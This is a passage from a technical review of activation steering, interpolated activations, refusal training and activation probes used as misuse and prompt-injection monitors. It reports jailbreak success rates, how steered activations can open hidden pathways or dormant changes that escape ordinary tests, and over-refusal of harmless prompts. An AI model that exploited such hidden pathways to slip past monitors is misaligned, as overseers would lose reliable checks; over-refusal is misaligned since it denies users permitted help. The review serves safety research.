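| B₂ | mixing with A₂ | 2λ − 2 | λ = 1/2 | 2 |

Steering B₁ flips the decision at a value of 2/3, and so does mixing B₁ with A₁. The two methods work through different units, but a researcher who compared only the decisions would find no difference between them.

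Mixing two activations cannot switch on a unit that is inactive at both. Like a linear probe's score, the unit's input at a mixture is the weighted average of its inputs at the endpoints, so if both of those are zero or negative, the average is too. The same holds for a mixture of any number of activations. Each class average is such a mixture, so a unit that is inactive on every activation in both classes is also inactive at any point between the two averages.

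Adding v to an individual activation is different because v subtracts the average of the starting class. Written out in terms of the natural activations, the steered point is:

B₁ + v = ½B₁ + ½A₁ + ½A₂ − ½B₂

The weights add up to 1, but one of them is negative. Unit 3 has an input of −2 at B₂, and multiplying that by −½ adds 1 to its input at the steered point. Mixing never uses negative weights, so a negative input can't push a unit towards firing.

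Mixing can, however, turn off units that are active at the endpoints. The midpoint between A₁ and A₂ is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three inputs are zero, so the circuit puts the average of class A in class B. Similarly, a model could refuse two requests but answer a mixture of them.

This also weakens one of Grant and colleagues' arguments. They moved the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations and found that it no longer counted as class A. They take this to confirm that the original flip came from the unnatural part of the activation. But the nearest mixture to B₁ + v is the class-A average, which the circuit would put in class B anyway. The activity of unit 3 is better evidence of a hidden pathway than the result of this test.

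The guarantee covers only one layer, because a unit in the next layer can be inactive at both endpoints and active between them. Suppose the activation is a single number, with endpoints at −1 and 1, and the first layer has the units ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). At either endpoint one of these units is 1 and the other is 0, but at the midpoint both are 0. A unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(0.5 − their sum) is then inactive at both endpoints and active for every λ between 1/4 and 3/4.

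Even the first layer of a real transformer does not quite meet the conditions. It rescales activations before using them, which can activate a silent unit. For example, a unit with input h₁ + h₂ − 1.2 gets −0.2 at (1, 0), at (0, 1) and at their midpoint. But if the layer first stretches the midpoint to length 1, the input becomes about 0.21. Attention also adds to the stream before the MLP receives it, and attention is not linear in the mixed activation. Many recent models also replace ReLU with smoother units that are seldom completely silent. Mixing is therefore safer than steering in the step immediately after the edit, but the difference could disappear over a language model's dozens of layers.

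An unnatural activation can also be harmless. In the toy circuit, adding any multiple of (2, 0, 5, −3) to an activation leaves all three inputs unchanged, even though that vector is about seven times as long as v. Distance from the natural activations is therefore a poor guide to whether a hidden pathway has become active.

The circuit proves only that hidden pathways are possible. In experiments on real networks, including an experiment that added differences between averages, Grant and colleagues found that edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. They did not show that such edits open hidden pathways in a language model, or how often this happens.

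### Dormant changes

An intervention can also leave the decision unchanged in one context and alter it in another. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and they demonstrate it by adding a third class, C, and a number c that represents the context. The circuit now chooses the class with the highest score, and chooses A if A and B tie:

A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B: 0.25

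C: unit 3 + c − 1

On natural activations, unit 3 is inactive, so the circuit can select C only if c is above 1.25. When B₁ is steered at full strength, unit 3 equals 0.5 and A and B tie at 0.25. The circuit therefore selects A in most contexts, but selects C when c is above 0.75.

At partial strength, the change can be invisible in an ordinary test. With α = 0.8, unit 3 equals 0.2, and the scores are 0.1 for A, 0.25 for B and c − 0.8 for C. In a context where c is 0, the circuit selects B, as it does without steering. When c is 1.1, the steered circuit selects C with a score of 0.3, while the unsteered circuit still selects B.

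For a language model, the context might be a system prompt or the user's next message. A steered activation could produce a normal-looking mixture of refusals and answers in single-turn tests, then different behaviour when the user follows up. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts, though nobody can test them all. Hidden pathways and dormant changes arise in later layers, so they don't affect a probe that reads the edited activation directly. But they become a problem if the researcher takes the probe's training labels from the model's replies.

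## What training near the boundary does to refusals and probes

A manufactured case is worth training on only if it improves decisions about real requests. Almost nobody has tested whether training on interpolated activations does this. The closest evidence comes from training on written prompts near the boundary, and from training a model while an optimiser perturbs its activations.

### Training refusals on boundary pairs

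The most informative experiment on refusals is the political one by López-Ávila and colleagues, which trained Qwen3-8B on refusals it had generated. They call this refusal steering, but it uses no steering vector. They put an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, sampled a reply, and kept it only if WildGuard, a separate guard model, classified it as a refusal. Retrying the failures with stronger instructions cut the number of prompts without a usable refusal from about 8,000 to 79.

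On harmful prompts, training simply makes the stored refusal more likely. On harmless prompts, it keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself from before training. The penalty at each token of the reply is:

KL = sum over possible next tokens of p₀ ln(p₀ / p)

Here p₀ is the frozen copy's probability for a token and p is the trained model's. Suppose there are only two possible openings, and the copy starts a refusal 5 per cent of the time. The penalty is zero if the trained model does the same, and about 0.33 if its rate has risen to 40 per cent. The copy therefore provides a soft label for every harmless prompt, based on a model's behaviour rather than a mixing formula. But the penalty can only preserve the copy's existing behaviour, including any over-refusals. That was a small risk here, because Qwen3-8B rarely over-refused before training.

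A generator made boundary pairs by turning each harmful prompt into two prompts on the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. One pair consists of a question about the Australian Border Force's role in the country's 2020 refugee policy and a request for an argument that its enforcement of the policy was malicious. In the main comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues added 4,986 harmless halves, and no harmful ones, to data that already contained tens of thousands of harmful political prompts.

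They tested the result on 1,539 held-out pairs. After four passes through the training data, the model wrongly refused 4.2 per cent of the harmless halves, compared with 32.9 per cent without the added prompts. It also correctly refused fewer of the harmful halves, 87.7 per cent compared with 91.9. That is about 443 fewer false refusals and 64 fewer correct ones. Whether this seven-to-one ratio is good enough depends on how much worse a missed refusal is than a false one, and on how often users send each kind of prompt.

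The improvement came from written text, but any 5,000 harmless prompts might have worked as well. López-Ávila and colleagues did not run a control designed to test this, though some of their other runs come close to one.

| Harmless prompts in training | Harmless halves refused | Harmful halves refused | XSTest refused | Unsafe replies on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 95.6 | 70.0 | 0.2 |
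| 5,000 ordinary, answered by another model | 53.0 | 90.6 | 13.2 | 18.5 |
| 4,954 ordinary, answered by Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 89.8 | 3.0 | 20.6 |
| 5,000 ordinary, answered by another model, and 5,000 boundary | 4.6 | 87.8 | 13.2 | 18.2 |

*Percentages for Qwen3-8B after 12 passes. The second and fourth rows use the same harmful data, and the other two use different versions of it.*

Training on ordinary prompts with the model's own answers almost eliminated over-refusal on XSTest, but the model still refused 31 per cent of the harmless halves of the pairs. Training on boundary prompts had a large effect on the pairs and none on XSTest. There is no run with 10,000 ordinary prompts. But after the first 5,000, the model still refused more than 50 per cent of the harmless halves, so another 5,000 seem unlikely to have brought the rate down to 4.6 per cent.

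Checking that the model had answered the boundary prompts made no significant difference, and adding those prompts hardly changed how often the model gave unsafe replies on other topics. The main effect also appeared in a second model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where false refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0 to 28.7 per cent and correct refusals from 85.3 to 81.0. Repeating three of the Qwen recipes with a different random seed changed false refusals on the pairs by at most 6.5 points, far less than the effect of the boundary prompts.

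The same generator wrote the training and test pairs, all of which are about politics. The prompts in each pair are close in subject but not ambiguous. Few people, for example, would want a model to refuse the factual question about the Border Force. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training on close contrasts, but it gives little evidence about requests on which people disagree. Choosing more carefully among prompts that are already close seems to add much less, since RASS's selected prompts beat random ones from the same pool by at most 1.3 points.

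*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead moves the harmful examples closer to the boundary, comparing refusal training on the hardest harmful prompts with training on randomly chosen ones. In an 8-billion-parameter model, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 2.1 per cent of the time after training on the hard prompts and 3.1 per cent after training on the random ones. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks cut refusals of such harmless prompts from 74–84 per cent to 30–51 per cent, but raised the attack success rates to 5.1 per cent with the hard prompts and 7.9 per cent with the random ones.

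The models trained on hard prompts stayed safer than those trained on random prompts, but they also kept more of their over-refusal. Across two model sizes, the harmless prompts removed 23 to 42 per cent of over-refusal in the hard-prompt models, compared with 41 to 62 per cent in the random-prompt models. The hard examples seem to have moved the boundary towards refusal more than they sharpened it. All of these examples were also text. The random prompts control for the harmful half of the data but not for the harmless half.

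### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training does alter activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version that works on triples of a harmful prompt, a refusal and a harmful reply:

1. Run the prompt through the model as far as a chosen layer.
2. Search for a perturbation δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the harmful reply as likely as possible when added to the prompt's activations.
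3. Leave δ in place and update the model so that the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely.
4. Train on ordinary conversations as well, to limit the damage to other behaviour.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) puts the two opposing goals into one expression:

min over the model's weights, max over |δ| < ε, of [loss(refusal) − loss(harmful reply)]

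In that paper's version, ε is 6.0, and the search takes 16 steps at each of four depths in the model.

Unlike a mixture, a worst-case perturbation can point in any direction and leaves the label unchanged. Suppose refusal depends on position along a single line, with the boundary at 0, a request for a gas recipe at 4 and the question about household chemicals at −2. A mixture two thirds of the way from the request to the question lies on the boundary and gets a harm label of one third. With ε at 6, the adversary can move the request's activation to −2, the same position as the question, and training still teaches the model to refuse fully there.

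Real activations differ in thousands of other directions, so an exact match is unlikely. But the training pushes the boundary only one way, away from harmful examples and towards harmless ones, which should make a model harder to attack and more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing activations during refusal training made Llama 3 8B more resistant to attacks, with almost no increase in over-refusal. They compared plain refusal training with a version that also perturbed the input vectors and four layers. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, fell from 14.3 to 3.3 per cent. For attacks that write the start of the model's reply, it fell from 13.5 to 6.8 per cent. The comparison controls for the training data but not for computation, since the perturbed version used nine times as much. Compliance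 with harmless requests fell only from 100 to 99.8 per cent, but the original model already complied with every request in that set, so the set was probably too easy to reveal over-refusal.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used OR-Bench instead and got a very different result. It compared several forms of latent adversarial training on three models. One form, ReFAT, moves harmful activations along the refusal direction towards the harmless average and trains the model to still refuse.

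Their own method learns 64 directions at once. It adds them at layer 10 and favours those whose shifts at layer 20 are large, consistent across prompts and different from one another. It scores the shifts with the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a matrix with one average shift per column. Two shifts of length 1 score 2 if they are at right angles but 1.41 if they are identical. Some of the directions produced role-play, and others produced code or replies in another language.

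| Model | Original | Targeted training | ReFAT | 64 learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 / 5.6 | 10.2 / 21.5 | 8.9 / 16.7 | 4.1 / 12.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.7 / 10.0 | 6.6 / 38.4 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.2 / 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 / 1.2 | 12.7 / 4.7 | 12.1 / 3.6 | 5.3 / 4.2 |

*Average StrongREJECT score over seven attacks, from 0 to 100 / percentage of harmless OR-Bench prompts refused. Lower is better for both.*

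Every method made every model more robust but at least nearly doubled over-refusal. Chen and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, so better tuning might narrow the gaps. Over-refusal rose even though their training data included 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts, separate from the test prompts, so real text near the boundary did not cancel the effect of the rest of the training.

They ran a control without perturbations on Qwen. The control model fitted the training refusals fastest but was much easier to attack, so the gain in robustness comes from the altered activations. They report attack scores for that run but not over-refusal, so some of the over-refusal in the table may come from ordinary refusal training, as it did in the political experiment.

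ReFAT comes closest to partial steering because its perturbation lies along the line between the class averages. It differs in that its label is always a refusal. A researcher could use smaller steps and soft labels, but the results on Qwen suggest that the step size would need to be chosen carefully. Chen and colleagues got their best robustness at a strength of 15. Stronger perturbations made the model slightly easier to attack and clearly increased over-refusal.

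The closest result for interpolated activations is in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (Xing, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Training against blends of harmful and harmless activations cut the success rate of an attack that uses such blends from 94 to 12 per cent. This makes the model more robust to attackers who can edit activations, which ordinary users cannot do, but the training could still have made its decisions on borderline prompts worse.

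### Probes trained on close negatives

The clearest evidence for probes concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) adds two kinds of harmless example to the training data: clean twins, which are matched conversations without the injection, and look-alikes, which resemble injections. A standard probe flagged a median of 80 per cent of the twins and 98 per cent of the look-alikes. A probe trained with these examples flagged 17 and 11 per cent, and still caught nearly all attacks in plain text.

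The new probe also used a better classifier, but a control probe with the same classifier, trained on the standard data, still flagged most of the twins and look-alikes. Adding clean twins alone, with the classifier and layer unchanged, lowered false alarms on twins from 57 to 22 per cent. Because the twins were additional examples, part of this improvement may come from having more data rather than from the kind of data. The large drop in false alarms also applies only to applications that the probe had seen in training. Even so, this is direct evidence that training on real text near a probe's boundary can correct errors there. The improvement would not have shown up in the standard evaluation, where all the probes had nearly perfect scores.

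The number of examples can matter by itself. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studies probes trained on one to ten examples of misbehaviour. Adding many ordinary negatives generally improved them, and adding positives written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. So if adding 1,000 interpolated points to a small training set improves a probe, it is worth also trying 1,000 ordinary activations for comparison. The searches described earlier found no probes trained on mixed activations that had been given even the first of these tests.

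### What the high-stakes and Gemini probes can tell us

McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on about 8,000 synthetic messages. GPT-4o first generated pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, then wrote a message for each, keeping the two as similar as it could. In one pair, a resident of a coastal town asks how to gather evidence of illegal dumping, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a composting project. These pairs resemble boundary pairs in form, but the final data contain no intermediate ratings.

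The test sets differed considerably from the training data and included medical notes and posts about mental health. On average, the best probes ranked a random high-stakes case above a random low-stakes one about 92 per cent of the time. At a threshold that falsely flags 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55 per cent for the best language-model monitor. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them correctly and 99 low-stakes ones falsely.

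Negative examples close to the boundary might fix some of the probe's errors. For example, it flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Nobody has tested whether training on such negatives would help this probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding 32 examples from the type of conversation the probe would monitor improved its ranking, but these examples were real text and were not ambiguous. They did not add 32 more synthetic messages as a control, though that would have enlarged the synthetic data by only 0.4 per cent and would hardly have mattered. Examples that match a probe's eventual use can evidently help it without being closer to its boundary.

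The shift was larger for Gemini's cyber-misuse probes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its scores over all those tokens will miss a short harmful request because the other tokens outweigh it. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most, but in a long prompt the other tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. The probe the team selected computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one.

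| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, short hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 99.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Selected probe, with windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1 | 0.7 | 14.1 |

*Percentages on test data.*

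Changing the probe's design worked almost as well as training on long prompts, which took 22 times as much compute. Neither change made probes reliable under other distribution shifts. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story.

These results don't show what the hard negatives contributed. One table in the paper lists them as training data, but the table giving the size of each part of the training set doesn't include them. Kramár and colleagues report no run without them. The test set for short hard negatives is also small. Its percentages fit a total of 149 prompts, so the selected probe's 6.7 per cent would be 10 false alarms and the plain attention probe's 10.1 per cent would be 15.

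Newer work may also leave out borderline cases. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) takes its labels from a language model and omits unlabelled stretches of text from both training and testing. If those stretches were the hardest for the model to label, the probe was neither trained nor tested on borderline cases.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

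In a two-stage monitor, the probe's score settles a case if it falls below a lower threshold τ₁ or above an upper threshold τ₂, and a larger model checks the rest. The larger model can correct the probe's mistakes between the thresholds, but not its confident mistakes, which fall outside them. Training near the boundary should therefore prioritize reducing confident mistakes. For example, a harmless security question that scores 0.95 causes a false alarm, while one that scores 0.5 only gets a second check.

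Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds by first assigning every case to the larger model, then moving cases back to the probe from both ends of the score range. At each step they moved the cases that added the least error for each call saved. Sometimes this reduced the error, because the probe was right where the larger model was wrong. Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Results were worse when more cases were sent to Flash than in the best setting.

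McKenzie and colleagues instead sent the cases nearest the median score to a larger model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second stage, sending 40 per cent of cases performed as well as using that model on all of them. But the median was near the boundary because half of their test cases were high-stakes. If only 1 per cent of real conversations were high-stakes, the median case would be an ordinary harmless one, and the rule would send easy cases to the larger model. They do not recommend this rule for deployment.

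Soft labels would also affect the second stage. Suppose τ₁ is 0.2 and τ₂ is 0.8, and training on mixtures halves every score before the sigmoid. Cases that used to score from 0.06 to 0.94 would now fall between the thresholds, so the larger model would receive more cases even though the probe had learned nothing new. An operator could undo this by resetting the thresholds, because halving the scores doesn't change their order. Training that improved the order would be more useful.

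In the prompt-injection study, at a roughly fixed number of second checks, the standard probe stopped a median of 79 per cent of successful attacks in applications seen during training. The better classifier raised this to 91 per cent on the same data, and adding close negatives to the data raised it to 95 per cent. Most of that gain came from the classifier, but the close negatives accounted for most of the drop in false alarms on look-alikes.

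## How to test interpolated points against real borderline cases

A researcher with one open chat model and enough prompts could check directly whether interpolated points resemble real borderline cases. The test has six steps:

1. Collect real prompts on which the model wavers, and keep them out of everything that follows until the comparisons.
2. Make interpolated points at which the model refuses equally often.
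3. Compare the activations of the two groups, at the edited layer and at later ones.
4. Compare everything the model writes, not only how often it refuses.
5. Compare the scores of probes trained for other purposes.
6. Train a probe, or the model's refusals, on the interpolated points and test the result on the real prompts.

Researchers have tried pieces of steps 3 to 5 on edited activations from other tasks, and their work helps in choosing what to measure.

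### Collecting prompts and matching points to them

Candidate prompts can come from OR-Bench-Hard, FalseReject and the two halves of boundary pairs. The researcher sends each prompt to the model 20 times and keeps it if the model refuses between 6 and 14 times.

One round of selection isn't enough. Suppose a pool contains 900 prompts with a true refusal rate of 20 per cent and 100 with a rate of 50 per cent. About 176 of the 900 would pass by chance, along with 96 of the 100, so nearly two thirds of the selected prompts would have a true rate of only 20 per cent. A second round with fresh replies would leave about 34 from the first group and 92 from the second. The refusal rate used for matching should come from a third set of replies, because selection biases the rates in the first two towards the middle.

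Several people should also judge whether each prompt deserves an answer, since a false alarm is an alarm on a harmless prompt. Holding the prompts out means not using them, or rewordings of them, to compute a steering vector, choose a layer or set a threshold.

For each real prompt, the researcher then picks a clear refusal and a clear compliance on the same subject, mixes their activations, and searches for the λ that gives the same refusal rate as the real prompt. Larsen found that wavering is uneven across topics, so if the subjects weren't matched, the real and interpolated groups might differ only in topic. A refusal rate estimated from 20 replies has a standard error of about 11 percentage points near the boundary, so the rate at the chosen λ also needs to be checked with fresh replies.

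The model can still attend to the words of the prompt that hosts the mixture, so each interpolated point is worth making twice, once inside the refused prompt and once inside the answered one. Some pairs may have no λ that works, perhaps because the replies turn to gibberish near the crossing. The researcher should report how many pairs failed, since dropping them without saying so would make interpolation look more reliable than it is.

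### Distance from natural activations

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to measure how far edited activations are from natural ones. This is the average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to turn it into another. Their baseline was the same distance measured between natural activations. For borderline cases, the baseline should be the distance between the activations of two halves of the real wavering prompts, rather than ordinary ones, because real borderline activations may themselves be unusual.

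The comparison has to use all coordinates together. In an example from Grant and colleagues, natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from a point at (r, 0) and the second from a point at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc, although each coordinate is within the natural range by itself. Affine steering makes this kind of edit, because it sets the position along the refusal direction and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

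Some measurable differences don't matter because they never change the model's output, like the harmless shift in the toy circuit. Grant and colleagues call the set of such shifts the behavioural null-space. Recording later layers helps to tell these differences from ones that matter. If the gap between the groups shrinks from layer to layer, relative to the baseline at each layer, the model is probably discarding it. A growing gap suggests that the layers are responding to something that real prompts lack.

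However, an interpolated point's closeness to a real borderline activation doesn't establish that the model behaves correctly there. Stable regions can have sharp edges, so even a very close point may produce only refusals.

### A generative model of activations

Distances to a sample depend on which prompts happen to be in it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, instead trained a network on the overall distribution of activations. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and it learned from a billion activations that Llama models produced while reading web text. Training works like this:

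1. Take a real activation and standardise it, so that each of its numbers has mean 0 and variance 1 across the data. Call the result z₀.
2. Draw a vector ε of random normal noise and a noise level t between 0 and 1.
3. Mix the two: z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.
4. Have the network predict ε − z₀ from z_t and t, and penalise the squared error.

The formula in step 3 is the mixup formula with noise in place of the second example. The network generates a new activation by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps until t reaches 0.

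Luo and colleagues checked the generated activations with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and covariances of two sets of activations. They also scored sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions.

| Model | Two sets of real activations | Sparse autoencoder | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 1.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 6.91 | 5.93 |

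*Fréchet distance from real activations, using the largest diffusion model for each Llama. Lower is better.*

The comparison gives the autoencoders an advantage, because they start from real activations and the diffusion model starts from noise. For Llama 1B, the diffusion model comes close to the best possible score. For Llama 8B, it is only slightly better than the autoencoder, so Luo and colleagues' description of its samples as "near-indistinguishable" from real activations seems too strong. They rely partly on a plot of the two main directions of variation, but the samples could differ from real activations in thousands of other directions. Even a distance of zero wouldn't prove that the samples are natural, because Finlayson and colleagues could still tell synthetic activations from natural ones with the same averages and correlations.

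For the test, a researcher needs a score for each individual point. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high prediction error might flag unusual activations, but they don't test this, and midpoints could defeat it. Suppose standardised activations were themselves random normal vectors of d numbers. At t = 0.5, z_t would carry no information about ε − z₀. The best prediction would then be zero, with an average squared error over the noise of:

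error = d + |z₀|²

A natural activation has |z₀|² close to d, so its error is about 2d. The midpoint of two unrelated activations has half that squared length, so its error is about 1.5d. The midpoint would therefore look more natural than almost any real activation, even though it lies in the empty region inside the shell where real activations concentrate. Real activations have much more structure than this, but the researcher should still treat an unusually low error as a warning too, and compare the midpoint's error with those of the real wavering prompts at the same token.

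Web text also contains few of the formatting tokens that come just before a chat model's reply, where refusal directions are usually measured. An ordinary chat request might therefore get a high error for reasons unrelated to refusal. Because the diffusion model processes each token separately, it can't detect whether a mixed token fits with its neighbours. It also covers only one middle layer. Luo and colleagues trained a version for all 16 layers of Llama 1B, which scored 0.66 at the middle layer, compared with 0.55 for the version trained only on that layer. Such a version could be used for later layers.

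### Correcting a point and measuring it again

The diffusion model can also alter a steered activation to make it more natural. Luo and colleagues mix the steered activation half and half with noise, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise in about 20 steps. The noise blurs the fine detail, and the diffusion model replaces it with detail typical of natural activations. Adding more noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the steering.

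The correction was tested on sentiment, three personality traits and 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder, but not on refusals. Corrected replies were more fluent at the same strength of the intended concept. In one comparison on an "evil" persona, correction allowed a strength of 3 instead of 2 at equal fluency, but that fluency was only 34 out of 100. In the sentiment tests, correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation. Partial steering towards refusal probably involves much smaller shifts, so it may benefit less from the correction.

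Correction can also move a point off the refusal boundary. Suppose natural activations form two tight clusters, at −1 for compliance and at 1 for refusal. A point at 0 becomes 0.5ε after mixing with noise, and the network moves it to the cluster on the same side of 0. Half of the corrected points would then be clear refusals and half clear compliances, but their average refusal rate would still be 50 per cent. The researcher therefore has to measure the refusal rate at each corrected point separately, and search for a new λ if it has changed.

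Applying the same correction to the activations of the real wavering prompts is a useful check. If these also turn into clear refusals or compliances, the correction is removing what makes a case borderline. The correction will probably do some damage even on ordinary text. When Luo and colleagues applied the procedure to natural activations throughout a passage, the prediction loss rose by 0.051 in the base version of Llama 8B and by 0.086 in the chat version, which the diffusion model had not been trained on. Sparse autoencoders raised it by about 0.2 in both.

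Grant and colleagues instead try to prevent the problem by adding a penalty while training an intervention, so that edited activations stay closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the gap between edited and natural activations without lowering the intervention's accuracy. The penalty requires a trainable intervention, whereas ordinary mixing has only λ to adjust.

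### Replies and probe scores

Two groups with equal refusal rates can still differ in their partial answers, full answers and broken replies. A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each kind. Larsen's request for a copyrighted passage got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. An interpolated point with 10 refusals and 10 full answers would differ from it by:

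(|0.50 − 0.50| + |0.35 − 0| + |0.15 − 0.50|) / 2 = 0.35

Two batches of 20 replies to that same request would typically differ by about 0.17 by chance alone, so a single pair is weak evidence. The researcher should average over all pairs and compare the result with the difference between repeated batches from the real prompts. Adding a follow-up user message to some runs could reveal dormant changes. Even if the replies match, the model may have produced them through a hidden pathway.

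Probes can detect some differences between mixtures and real borderline prompts that the model's replies don't reveal. A researcher could train probes on ordinary prompts to detect whether a request is fictional, asks for exact quantities or mentions a victim. At the edited layer, a linear probe's score for a mixture can be calculated from its scores for the endpoints, so only the scores for the real borderline prompts are new information. If these are consistently higher or lower than the scores for the matched mixtures, the real cases lie off the straight line in a way that the probe can detect. At later layers, the researcher has to measure both sets of scores. Matching scores show agreement only on the properties that the probes were trained to detect.

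### Translating activations into text

Tools that describe activations in words could reveal differences that nobody anticipated. One such tool is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested these models on seven classification tasks that were not in their training data, such as identifying a text's topic or language from one token's activation. The oracles could do these tasks, while untrained models were close to chance.

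An oracle doesn't reliably indicate how confident it is in its answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating this confidence, using four oracles that had to recover a secret word fine-tuned into a model. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number gave no useful signal. For free-text answers, agreement among 20 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence. Scoring a list of possible answers gave higher accuracy and was the best method for separating correct answers from wrong ones. For the novelist's request about the locked bathroom, the list might include a writer who wants plausible detail and a person planning a poisoning. The researcher would score the same list on the real prompt and on its matched point.

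An oracle can also miss a concept that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can describe, and studies fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention harm, that is therefore weak evidence that the activation contains no harm concept.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that needs no question. One language model turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. The versions for three Claude models recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in activations. At 70 per cent, a typical rebuilt activation misses by about 0.55 times the usual distance between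 an activation and the overall average. The midpoint of two unrelated activations is about 0.71 times that distance from either endpoint, so the tool's normal error is almost as large as the difference it would need to detect.

Its descriptions contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text the model had read, and found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. They also report that rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 per cent in either direction. In one test with a query about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

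Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic sees more urgency in improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect activations, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That is a reason to improve text descriptions of activations, but it doesn't make them more accurate. The descriptions also take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so they consider it impractical to run on every token of a production training run. Compute matters less for this test, which needs descriptions of only a few tokens per prompt.

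Interpolated points may be harder to describe than real prompts, because these tools learned from natural activations. The closest evidence on edited activations comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards or away from the belief that it was being tested. At a tenth of the average activation length, steering towards the belief increased mentions of testing in the descriptions on all six test sets, and steering away reduced them. The tool can evidently detect a small change along a direction with a clear meaning. The experiment doesn't show whether it would describe a mixture of two requests as a mixture or invent a single request to account for it.

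A researcher can check whether the tool describes both parts of a mixture by testing it on known contents, such as a recipe for bread and a question about tax. If it describes only one of them, or a third subject, its descriptions of borderline points deserve little trust. A researcher can also measure the error when the tool rebuilds activations from its descriptions. If the error is much higher for interpolated points than for real borderline prompts, the descriptions have left out something that distinguishes the two. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1, so their tool can't detect that a midpoint is too short.

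### Training with the right controls

The most practical test is whether training a probe on the interpolated points reduces its errors on real borderline prompts. The researcher trains several probes on the same clear examples, adding different extra data to each probe's training set.

| Added to the clear examples | What a comparison with the interpolated points tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | whether the points help at all |
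| Random shifts of equal length | whether any disturbance would help as much |
| The same number of ordinary examples | whether more data would help as much |
| Real boundary pairs | whether writing prompts would work better |

The randomly shifted activations should carry the same soft labels as the mixtures, since soft labels alone lower a probe's confidence. Purely random directions are also too easy a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with the probe's weights, so the shift hardly changes the score. A harder control uses the difference between the activations of two harmless prompts, rescaled to the same length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded", and steered Opus 4.6 with the resulting change in the rebuilt activation. The model gave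 the odd number that the user had asked for more often than when it was steered with a random vector, which served as the control.

The endpoints of the mixtures should come from the clear examples used to train every probe, because otherwise the interpolated points also bring in new real data. Each probe needs its own threshold, set on separate prompts so that all the probes catch the same share of clear misuse. Without this step, a probe could produce fewer false alarms merely because its scores had fallen. The researcher should also count missed detections on harmful borderline prompts.

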